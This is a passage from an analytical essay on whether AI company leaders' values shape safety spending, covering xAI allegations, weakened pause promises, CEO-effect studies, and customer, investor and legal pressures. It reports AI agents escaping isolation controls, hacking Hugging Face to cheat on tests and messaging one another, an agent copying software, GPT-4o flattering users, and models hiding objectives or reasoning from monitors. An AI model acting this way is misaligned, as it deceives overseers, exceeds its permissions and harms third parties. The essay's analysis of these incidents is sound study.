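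According to the lawsuit, Musk expected xAI to test safety properly and Ba ignored his instructions. If that is true, the company neglected safety against its owner's wishes, and Musk's values would explain very little of that neglect. It would also weaken step 4, since a leader's concern for humanity can't improve safety if managers don't act on it. But the employee quoted by The Verge blames Musk himself. Both accounts could be accurate if Musk wanted xAI to test whether Grok would help with weapons but objected to limits on what it could say or draw.

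Kim later testified before the New York City Council about his time at xAI. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports his claim that his boss said ensuring AI safety was useless because AI would "kill us all anyway". If Kim's boss said this and meant it, he was a fatalist, who thought that no safety project could reduce the chance of extinction. He was not a disbeliever, and he was not necessarily indifferent to human survival. Someone who cared about humanity but was sure it would die out would spend as little on prevention as someone who didn't care. One might still expect the person who cared to stop building the AI, unless they thought that stopping would be equally useless.

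No court has ruled on Kim's claims. He is seeking damages and now leads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks he says xAI ignored, so he has a financial and professional interest in the dispute. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the lawsuit. At the October hearing, a SpaceX official said under oath that she did not know about his dismissal or his allegations.

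### Four companies that weakened their promises to pause

The index also contains evidence about delay, one of the three ways of investing in alignment. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped a published promise to hold back a model if it became too dangerous.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever its models outgrew its safety procedures | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
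| OpenAI | Release only models whose remaining risk is "medium" or lower | Halt development at "critical" risk until it has specified safeguards, but possibly adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold | No commitment to pause |
| Meta | Stop development at critical risk and withhold release at high risk | Continue with measures to reduce the risk |

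A shared cause is more likely than a separate one for each company. Anthropic and OpenAI both refer to competitors in their new terms. Anthropic argues that the chance of catastrophe depends on several developers, so strict precautions by one company could be counterproductive if the others carry on. This argument resembles Polborn's race model, in which careful players loosen their restrictions to match the most reckless one. OpenAI made its change in April 2025, and Anthropic and Meta made theirs in 2026, which would also fit companies following one another. Indifference is a less simple explanation, because the leaders of the four companies would all have to be indifferent.

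Competition may not fully explain why the companies dropped their promises to stop at a dangerous level. Such a promise is easy to keep while the level is far away. According to the Future of Life Institute, by the first half of 2026 models had crossed thresholds that the developers themselves considered too consequential for unrestricted release, so the companies dropped the promises just as they were becoming hard to keep. A leader who had never meant to keep such a promise would act the same way as one who had meant it but then found it too hard to keep.

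The changes imply a rough upper limit on how much the leaders care about humanity, because none of the four companies was willing to keep an unconditional promise that might let its rivals overtake it. The leaders could still care considerably, since in Gan's model such concern only partly slows a race.

If competition were the main cause, leaders should be more willing to pause together than alone. Their public statements fit this. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. All three made their support conditional on several well-funded developers in different countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause. Leaders give up very little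 by supporting an agreement that may never exist, so an indifferent leader could have said the same.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley and one of the seven reviewers, is more critical. In a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, he says companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The new policies don't go quite that far. Meta's policy still requires measures to reduce the risk, and OpenAI's still provides for a halt at the critical level. His criticism is fairest where a company has kept the power to decide whether its own precautions are good enough.

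In a smaller failure to delay, OpenAI let many of its own teams use a model before outside experts had finished their safety tests, according to its survey answers. An AI that tried to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company could have done so during that period, and OpenAI acknowledges that internal use becomes a risk as models get better at hacking. Waiting for the tests would have slowed some of OpenAI's work but would not have lost it any customers.

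### Staff, money and computing power

Grades and promises measure alignment investment only indirectly. The number of people each company employs on alignment and the share of its computing power they get would be far more useful measures. In its survey, the institute asked companies to describe their technical safety teams and estimate how many full-time researchers and engineers worked on them. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, reporting "10+" people in a safety centre that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting round a model's safeguards.

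OpenAI listed eight groups and projects, including work on whether models scheme against their developers. Anthropic named teams for alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing dangerous capabilities, among others. Meta also named its teams. None of the three companies said how many people worked on them. The survey's nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams don't cover computing power.

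BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports Kim's testimony that only three of xAI's 200 technical employees (1.5%) worked on AI safety training while he was there. This is one former employee's count, and it may leave out people who tested models or protected them from attack. Without comparable figures from other developers, it also can't show how unusual xAI was.

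The public funding figures mostly cover gifts to outsiders. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research set up by the UK AI Security Institute. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm, has initially committed $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience, and in March it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. Resilience includes independent testing and industry standards as well as basic safety research, so it is unclear how much will go to alignment. These figures also don't show how much OpenAI spends on its own researchers.

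#### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known commitment of computing power to alignment in July 2023. It promised 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, to be used over four years, to a new team called Superalignment. The team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, was meant to work out how to control AI much smarter than people.

Less than a year later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more.

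Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have amounted to less than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the computing power the company had in mid-2023. If that total grew fourfold, the same amount would be 5% of it, and if it grew tenfold, 2%.

Altman led OpenAI when it made the promise and when it dissolved the team. In May 2023 he had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He may have been sincere and still favored products each time they needed the same chips as the team. OpenAI has not published the budget records that could show whether anyone considered the risk of extinction when refusing the team's requests.

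## Studies of executives' values and company spending in other industries

Nine AI developers are too few to show whether a leader's values change what a company spends on safety, but researchers who study other industries can compare thousands of executives. Many of them start from Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason's 1984 theory that companies reflect their top managers. According to the theory, executives face more information than anyone could weigh properly, so they rely on their own experience and values, and two people in the same job may therefore decide differently.

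Other theorists doubt that it makes much difference who runs a company. Companies are slow to change and tend to copy one another, so a new chief executive may do little that the old one wouldn't have done. If these theorists are right, step 4 of the argument about AI leaders fails, because even a leader indifferent to human survival would have little power over budgets.

### Following managers from one company to another

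To separate managers' influence from companies' habits, *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed people who changed jobs. Its sample was slightly over 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999. Bertrand and Schoar predicted the companies' decisions from their usual behaviour, their finances and the year, then checked how much the prediction improved when they added who was in charge. On average, this explained over four percentage points more of the variation, with gains of about five points for research spending and 11 for the number of acquisitions.

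Individual managers differed a lot, though four points may sound small. The gap in capital investment between managers at the 75th and 25th percentiles was two thirds of the average investment rate. Managers also kept their habits when they changed companies, and company policy mostly changed after they arrived, not in the three years before.

Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured managers' causal effects. Companies don't hire at random, and a board that already wants to expand may look for a manager known for expanding companies, who would then be carrying out the board's wishes.

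Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) tried to repeat Bertrand and Schoar's study in *Revisiting managerial “style”* and generally found weaker effects. They then shuffled managers into companies where they had never worked, and these made-up careers explained company policy about as well as the real ones. Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model for firm-level dependent variables*, used simulated data to show that the shuffling test can miss real effects when few managers change companies. Managers may therefore still have their own styles, but Bertrand and Schoar's four points are no longer secure evidence of this.

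### How much is luck

A similar dispute concerns the "CEO effect", the share of the differences in companies' results that depends on who is chief executive. In 2014 Markus Fitza measured this share for profits and got 17.7%. He then replaced the profits with random numbers and still got 13.3%. He concluded that a CEO effect of only about 4 or 5% could clearly be distinguished from chance.

Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the exercise with 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies and got 11% from random numbers. This happens because the model, after fitting an average for each company, fits 2,228 more, one for each chief executive after the first at each company. The sample contains 20,348 yearly results, so each of these extra averages absorbs about one part in 20,348 of purely random variation, and together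 they absorb 11%.

When Quigley and Graffin applied the standard statistical correction for this, they found a CEO effect of 13% with real profits and zero with random ones. A different model, designed for data that groups CEOs within companies and companies within industries, gave 21.8% and 0.1%, respectively.

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method researchers use. One such assumption is that luck can last for years. If a product happens to sell well for five years, whoever is in charge will look skilled, and a correction that treats each year's luck as independent won't remove that false impression.

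Spending on other people's welfare should depend less on luck than profits do, because somebody has to decide on it. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, therefore studied corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary policies that benefit people other than the owners. They used ratings of 819 American companies under 1,199 chief executives, covering matters such as employees, the environment, human rights and products, and compared each chief executive's record with the conditions they inherited. The chief executive accounted for 29.8% of the variation in scores, inherited conditions for 33.8%, and industry and year for another 8%. In a second set of ratings, the chief executive's share was 30.3%.

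The result also held among 359 handovers that followed a death, an illness or an ordinary retirement, which a board is less likely to have timed to coincide with a change of policy. The chief executive's share was still 26.9% in this group.

If 30% is right, replacing an average leader with one who is a standard deviation more generous would raise a company's score by a little over half a standard deviation. That is a considerable effect, but it includes everything that distinguishes one leader's tenure from another's, such as the leader's skill or a scandal during it that forces the company to reform. The share was lower, at 21.2%, for the part of the ratings that counts problems rather than good deeds. Alignment is mostly about preventing harm, so the lower figure may be the better guide.

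### Politics, daughters and disasters

*Political Ideologies of CEOs* (Chin, Hambrick and Treviño, 2013) used political donations as a sign of what executives care about. It coded the donations that 249 chief executives had made in the ten years before they got the job, so that the job could not have influenced the donations. Companies advanced more on social responsibility under liberal chief executives than under conservative ones, and the difference was greater when the chief executive had more power.

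When profits were poor, liberals largely kept their social programmes going, while conservatives cut theirs. In a passage that Social Science Space (2013) reprinted, Chin and colleagues call the conservatives "fair weather supporters", who back such programmes when they think the company can spare the money.

Other evidence is mixed. *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility*, a 2019 study of 751 American chief executives, linked liberal politics to more responsible and less irresponsible corporate conduct. Bayat and Goergen (2025) found that conservative chief executives of large American companies in the S&P 500 paid out more to shareholders. But Petrenko and colleagues (2016) found that a chief executive's politics did not predict corporate social responsibility. Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick (2017), in *Red, blue, and purple firms*, found that employees'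 political donations also predict corporate social responsibility. Some of the apparent influence of chief executives may therefore come from employees who share their politics.

The sex of a chief executive's children is a better starting point for showing cause, because parents rarely choose it. In *Shaped by Their Daughters*, Cronqvist and Yu (2017) studied 416 chief executives of S&P 500 companies and their 1,084 children. They reasoned that women may care more about other people's welfare on average and that parents take on some of their children's concerns. Companies whose chief executive had a daughter scored about 9.1% higher on social responsibility than the median company, which was about a quarter of the difference associated with having a female chief executive. The effect was similar when they compared successive chief executives of the same company.

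Cronqvist and Yu also express the effect as extra social spending of 10.4% of net income a year, which seems too high. Wernicke and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's 500 largest companies spend $20 billion a year on social responsibility, an average of $40 million each. That is a tenth of profits only for a company earning $400 million a year, and companies of that size usually earn much more. The two estimates may define social spending differently, but the 9.1% figure is safer to rely on.

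Childhood experience can also affect how much risk executives take. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving* (Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau, 2017) used records of natural disasters in each American county to work out which ones 1,711 chief executives had probably lived through between the ages of five and 15. Those who had experienced disasters without extremely bad consequences ran their companies more boldly in borrowing, cash reserves and acquisitions, while those who had seen the worst disasters were more cautious. Lundquist College of Business' *Building the Risk-Loving CEO* defines a mild disaster as one with less than $10,000 of property damage and at most one death.

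This suggests that an AI leader who has come through several minor AI accidents unharmed might become less afraid of a major one, whether or not they are indifferent to human survival. But the executives in the study were mostly risking money. An executive who lives beside their company's chemical plant is in a position more like an AI leader's, since one accident could kill them and their neighbours. Comparing such executives with those who live far from their plants would help show how much safety comes from self-preservation alone.

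### Managerial discretion at AI companies

Executives can act on their values only if they have the freedom to do so. Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein called this freedom managerial discretion in 1987 and used it to explain why leaders matter a great deal in some companies and hardly at all in others. Discretion tends to be greater when an industry is volatile, when nobody is sure which strategy works, and when the company has resources to spare.

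Frontier AI is volatile, and nobody can prove how much alignment research is enough, so a leader can defend a large budget or a small one. In their theoretical paper *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos argue that complex environments magnify differences between managers, who have limited attention and use it in ways that reinforce their initial differences. A chief executive who knows products well might therefore neglect alignment without having any view about human extinction.

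In Wernicke and colleagues' data, executives' discretion made less difference than one might expect. The chief executive accounted for 32.7% of the variation in companies' social responsibility in industries that allow leaders a lot of freedom and 27% in those that allow little. Plentiful resources made about the same difference. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo found that managers had more effect on a company's exposure to swings in the whole market if the company was small or had no independent board.

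#### Who can remove the leader

Elon Musk has the most secure position. When SpaceX, xAI's parent company, filed to go public in May 2026, he held 85.1% of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that only Class B shareholders can vote to remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he controls that vote. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its prospectus for investors, his Class B shares also let him elect a majority of the board, and he can elect the remaining directors too as long as he holds most of the combined votes.

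Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. Larry Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin have long held a majority of Alphabet's votes together through similar shares. Page therefore kept a large say in who runs Google after he stopped running it, although choosing a chief executive gives him only indirect influence over its safety budget.

OpenAI and Anthropic have more formal checks on their leaders. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five people with no financial stake in the company who choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), this means it must balance shareholders' interests against developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That duty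 would restrain a leader indifferent to human survival less if the directors used Bostrom's broad definition of humanity, which includes AI successors.

Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, but as the company prepared to go public, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported a plan to give him and the other founders extra votes. These votes would help the founders resist outside shareholders, who may care more about profit than safety, but they would also protect a founder who had come to care less about safety.

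#### Which decisions leave most room

Having enough votes to dismiss a chief executive doesn't ensure that managers follow instructions. If Devin Kim's allegations are true, xAI neglected safety testing that Musk expected it to do, even though he controlled the company. A trust or foundation that can replace directors may also never learn that a research team asked for more computing power and didn't get it.

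Executives' personal values probably have the most influence on decisions that few outsiders see and that have no accepted right answer. They have less influence on launch dates, because rivals and investors notice a delay at once, and in models of the AI race even leaders who fear catastrophe stand to lose by waiting.

A leader can also influence a company through appointments. *Selection or Socialization* (2025) followed executives' careers and political donations at 823 American companies from 2000 to 2022. Top management teams under strongly partisan chief executives became more alike politically and moved further from the centre. If attitudes to human survival spread in the same way, replacing an indifferent leader might not change much, because executives who shared that indifference would still be running the company.

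### Applying the findings to alignment

The studies support the idea that a leader's values can change what a company does for other people. The best causal evidence, from executives with daughters, points to a change of about a tenth. If indifference to human survival reduced safety spending by the same proportion, the caring leader's budget in the earlier worked example without product losses would fall from $7.8 billion to about $7.1 billion, and the chance of extinction would rise from 0.10% to 0.14%. Those budgets are invented, but they show that a modest cut in spending can raise the remaining risk by a much larger proportion, here about 40%.

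The true effect could be much larger or smaller than a tenth. These researchers studied ordinary differences, such as how liberal an executive is, rather than attitudes to human extinction, and nearly everyone in their samples presumably wanted humanity to survive. Complete indifference is much more extreme and might have a much larger effect. But alignment has more commercial value than most community programmes, which would limit how much even an indifferent leader cut.

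Outsiders can also see a company's social responsibility more easily than its work on existential safety. Companies score well in the ratings for policies they can publicise, and an executive may adopt these policies to impress customers or recruits. Research on whether a future model might deceive its developers brings a company less of this recognition, so a leader's own concern may account for more of the spending on it.

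Chin and colleagues' finding about poor years may be more useful for AI than any of the effect sizes. An indifferent leader might fund alignment as generously as a caring one while money and chips are plentiful, and spend less only when these run short. Comparing average budgets could miss this difference. OpenAI's refusals to give its Superalignment team more computing power fit this pattern, but a leader who cared about extinction and thought the company couldn't survive without better products might also have refused.

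Researchers can't simply repeat these studies on AI companies. Bertrand and Schoar could separate managers' effects from companies' effects only because some managers moved between companies, but Musk and Amodei have led xAI and Anthropic since founding them. Their values and their companies' habits have developed together, and nobody can yet compare how either company behaves under another leader.

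## Customers, incidents and reputation as pressures toward safety

Musk's and Amodei's companies have to sell products, whatever either man values. Even a leader indifferent to human survival loses money when a model fails to follow instructions, deceives customers or causes a scandal. Such losses are a counterpressure, meaning anything other than a leader's own concern for humanity that rewards safety or punishes its neglect. In the earlier worked example, product losses made an indifferent leader spend almost as much on safety as a caring one when the research that prevented those losses also prevented extinction. Real customers may pay for much less of the research that prevents extinction.

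### Why alignment sells

A business that uses an AI agent to reconcile its accounts wants the agent to follow instructions and report when it can't finish. If the agent invents the missing figures, the business may not find out until an audit, and will then blame the developer.

Some well-known alignment research became commercially valuable because it made AI models more useful. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei, Leike, Legg and two colleagues trained AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better, because it is hard to specify exactly what a machine should do. OpenAI later used this method to make language models follow instructions. In 2022, it found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from a model over 100 times larger that had only learned to predict text. OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT, released the same year. Even a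 leader indifferent to humanity's future would have had a commercial reason to fund this research.

Research into why agents cheat helps customers in the same way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's agents broke into other firms' systems mainly to cheat on difficult tests. During the investigation, OpenAI also found an agent that had copied a piece of software it had been told to recreate. A customer who had ordered that software would have paid for copied code.

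### Scandals over products

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Users posted mocking examples, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. The episode embarrassed OpenAI but did it little other harm. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that people who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking future launches.

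So users' approval had helped create the flattery that OpenAI then removed because users mocked it. Users were also inconsistent afterwards. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, enough people missed the old model's warmth that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

xAI reacted more slowly to a worse scandal, the uproar over Grok's sexualised images, which was at its height in January 2026. xAI first restricted image generation on its social network, X, to paying subscribers, and only later stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothes. By then governments were threatening action, so customers can't take all the credit for the change. Investors seem to have been untroubled. xAI announced early that month, with the uproar under way, that it had raised $20 billion, more than it had sought.

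The most serious cases involve deaths. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denied causing his death. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI later barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. Such lawsuits can force a company to pay damages and disclose internal messages about how it weighed safety against speed.

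None of these responses required a leader who cared about humanity, which counts against the argument that indifference leads to neglect. But each addressed a narrow problem. A filter on Grok's images protects the people in the photographs but doesn't show whether a more capable model would deceive its developer. The flattery comes closest to the larger problem, because a model that learns to please its raters has learned something other than what they wanted. Even in that case, OpenAI could fix the immediate problem by restoring the previous version.

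### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models. Agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) adds that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The model mainly responsible was for internal research only, and OpenAI says the events did not affect customers' data or the products they use.

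OpenAI responded much more strongly than it had to any of the product scandals. It paused some of its training for two weeks, the first time it had paused development over safety, and on 18 August its largest planned training runs of one kind were still on hold. It also began isolating models more strictly and monitoring them more during training. Staff must now stop a run if the monitoring raises an alarm and they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

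Forlini reports that outside experts estimate the investigation used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power. OpenAI's February commitment to independent alignment research, $7.5 million, falls within that range. Forlini also reports that the new safeguards add about 20% on average to the computing needed for some parts of training. This continuing expense probably matters more than the cost of the investigation.

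Much of this spending bears directly on existential safety, since people who fear extinction worry about an AI escaping its developer's control. A leader indifferent to human survival could also have approved it, because a developer whose models hack other companies faces lawsuits, angry business partners and customers who worry that they will be hacked next.

Commercial pressure may not have caused the pause, though. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach. It had separately concluded that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the breach, posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk, and its safety policy required a halt at that level. OpenAI had loosened that policy the year before, but it seems to have followed the remaining requirements. Either the breach or the Astra finding might have been enough to cause the pause, and nobody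 outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

The pause was also limited, as work on products for customers continued throughout. OpenAI delayed Astra but released it in early September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

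Outside pressure came late as well. An internal team had noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what this meant. OpenAI concedes in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. During those weeks no customer had lost anything and no journalist knew, so only OpenAI's own curiosity or concern could have led it to investigate. A leader's values may therefore matter most before anyone else knows of a problem. By early August, with the breach public, OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

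The breach may have made other developers more open. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts four Anthropic models that did so. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

### Business customers, insurers and investors

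Anthropic is the natural place to look for customers who reward safety, because it presents itself as the responsible developer. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company courts businesses by emphasising how seriously it takes safety. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to figures from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

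Those businesses may simply have liked its models. Some were already complaining about the price, and one technology executive told Axios that the risk of companies switching to cheaper models was "existential" and growing. A business that would switch suppliers to save money is unlikely to pay much extra for research on extinction risk.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz considers this slow by the company's standards, says that it struggled relative to OpenAI, and mainly blames a period in which its models compared poorly with its rivals'. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same quarter. If customers had cared a great deal about the breach, Anthropic should have gained from it. Anthropic might have grown even more slowly without the breach, but the release of an impressive model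 seems to have mattered more to customers than the worst safety failure of the year.

Customers can also punish developers for caution. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, drop them or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned its position on safety could provoke a "political backlash".

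#### Insurers

Insurers could reward safety by charging careful developers less. Insurance costs give Anthropic some reason to avoid ordinary harm. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that the company's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, that the cost of insuring its directors and officers is rising, and that it has promised to cover other parties' losses without limit (uncapped indemnities). If those promises include damage done by a model, Anthropic pays more of the cost of unreliability than a software company normally would.

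A rising insurance premium encourages safety only if the developer can lower it by being careful, and there is no public evidence that insurers set AI developers' premiums this way. Insurance is also least useful against the largest harms. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry.

#### Investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. By Ortutay's count, 93 of its 335 pages describe risks to the business, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. The risks include models that act harmfully without human direction, and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A month earlier, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had asked how the company's lawyers would word such a risk.

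The length of the list of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing shows little about how much the company spends on preventing them. Companies disclose risks partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding them, and a leader who was indifferent to human survival would take the same legal advice. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that a prospectus covers dangers to shareholders but little of the danger to everyone else. He proposes a second document for the public.

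Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. That gives each developer a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but a careless developer bears only part of the damage it causes. Anthropic also said that it might delay, restrict or withhold a model if tests showed a need for more work, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

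Mowshowitz thinks that in its prospectus Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, the developer with the strongest reputation for safety expected investors to see costly precautions as a drawback. But a prospectus is meant to attract investors, so the company may be more willing to bear those costs than it told them.

Outside shareholders can't easily force a change, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out a structure in which the founders' extra votes come to 50.1% of the total on ordinary matters. Investors can still sell their shares, and SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that if OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot, analysts could judge Anthropic slow and too safe.

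*Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reported on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. Listing on the stock market evidently did not prevent the delay. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as ruling out Anthropic slowing down on its own, but postponing one training run is a much smaller step than holding back while rivals overtake. Customers and shareholders will have a better idea of how much the delay hurt Anthropic once those rivals release their next models.

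### When opinions are the scandal

A company's reputation can also suffer from what its people say about humanity. Michael Druggan left xAI after posting in favour of AI replacing humans. AI Frontiers quotes him as saying the reason was "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy".

The essay infers that others with similar opinions now keep quiet, certainly in public and possibly at work. One departure can't establish that, but the incentive to keep quiet is clear, and Amodei faced a similar one when he denied favouring handover.

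Hiding the belief could still restrain someone a little, because they would have to oppose a safety project on other grounds, such as its cost, and colleagues can challenge those. The restraint is weak because alignment research is expensive and its results are uncertain, so such objections are nearly always available and often reasonable.

Druggan's departure does not seem to have made xAI safer, since the company received a failing grade in the 2026 *AI Safety Index*. The person penalized was also an employee, whereas nobody could have dismissed Musk for his later remark about a biological bootloader. Episodes like this probably make successionists harder to identify without changing much of what they do.

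### Dangers that customers cannot see

Customers pay for behaviour they can observe in products they already use, soon enough to affect whether they renew a contract. The model behind the Hugging Face breach was never for sale, so it met none of these conditions. Research on failures that appear only in far more capable systems doesn't meet them either, and those failures are the most likely to end in extinction.

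Good behaviour in a product may also be a poor guide to what a model would do with more power. Before he joined OpenAI, Dean Ball told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that an AI seeking power would probably try to create enormous economic value, much as successful businesses do. It would therefore be very hard to tell whether developers had solved alignment. Ball thinks a model is unlikely to turn on humanity, so this troubles him less. For anyone who considers that more likely, satisfied customers and growing sales are almost no evidence of safety.

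Developers also have difficulty judging alignment. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline. If developers can't measure alignment, customers can't reward them for improving it.

Commercial pressure could even encourage the wrong fix. OpenAI now relies partly on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. A developer that wanted only to avoid complaints could train a model until suspicious reasoning stopped appearing, without checking whether the model had stopped cheating or had learned to hide it. Customers would see the same improvement either way. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had designed its training to reduce this danger. A leader who cares about later, more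 powerful models has a much stronger reason to insist on such training than one who cares only about this year's sales.

Customers also reward speed. Mills notes that Anthropic says its success depends on having the best frontier models, and admits that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Anthropic takes in $16.8 billion a quarter, or about $5.6 billion a month. If delaying a new model by a month lost it only 5% of a month's sales, the delay would cost $280 million, nearly 19 times the highest estimate of the cost of the computing OpenAI used to investigate the breach. An indifferent leader might approve the investigation but refuse the delay unless customers could see what the extra month was for.

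## Laws and regulators as pressures toward safety

Customers may not pay for an extra month of testing, but a law can require it of every developer at once, including those whose leaders don't care about humanity.

### How a legal minimum works

In the earlier worked example without product losses, a caring leader spent $7.8 billion on safety, an indifferent leader spent $1.8 billion, and an indifferent leader who accepted their own death spent nothing. If a law required at least $5 billion, the caring leader would still spend $7.8 billion, but the other two would each spend $5 billion. This would cut their chances of causing extinction from 2% and 5% to 0.4%. Their risk would still be about four times the caring leader's, but most of the difference in spending would be gone.

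A minimum safety standard also protects careful leaders from careless rivals. In Gan's race model, a common rule made purely commercial developers far more cautious. A government can impose such a rule on the whole industry, which no single company can do.

Companies will obey a legal minimum only if breaking it costs more than complying. The indifferent leader in the example would save $3.2 billion by ignoring the law, so a $1 million fine would not deter it unless the regulator could also stop the company from selling its models.

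### What the main rules require

California, New York and the European Union have the rules that most directly address catastrophic AI risk. None of these rules requires developers to spend a minimum amount on alignment.

| Rule | Main duties | Maximum fine | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise risk assessments, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
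| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents, plus registration and fees | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce the largest risks, go ahead only if they are acceptable, report to the EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

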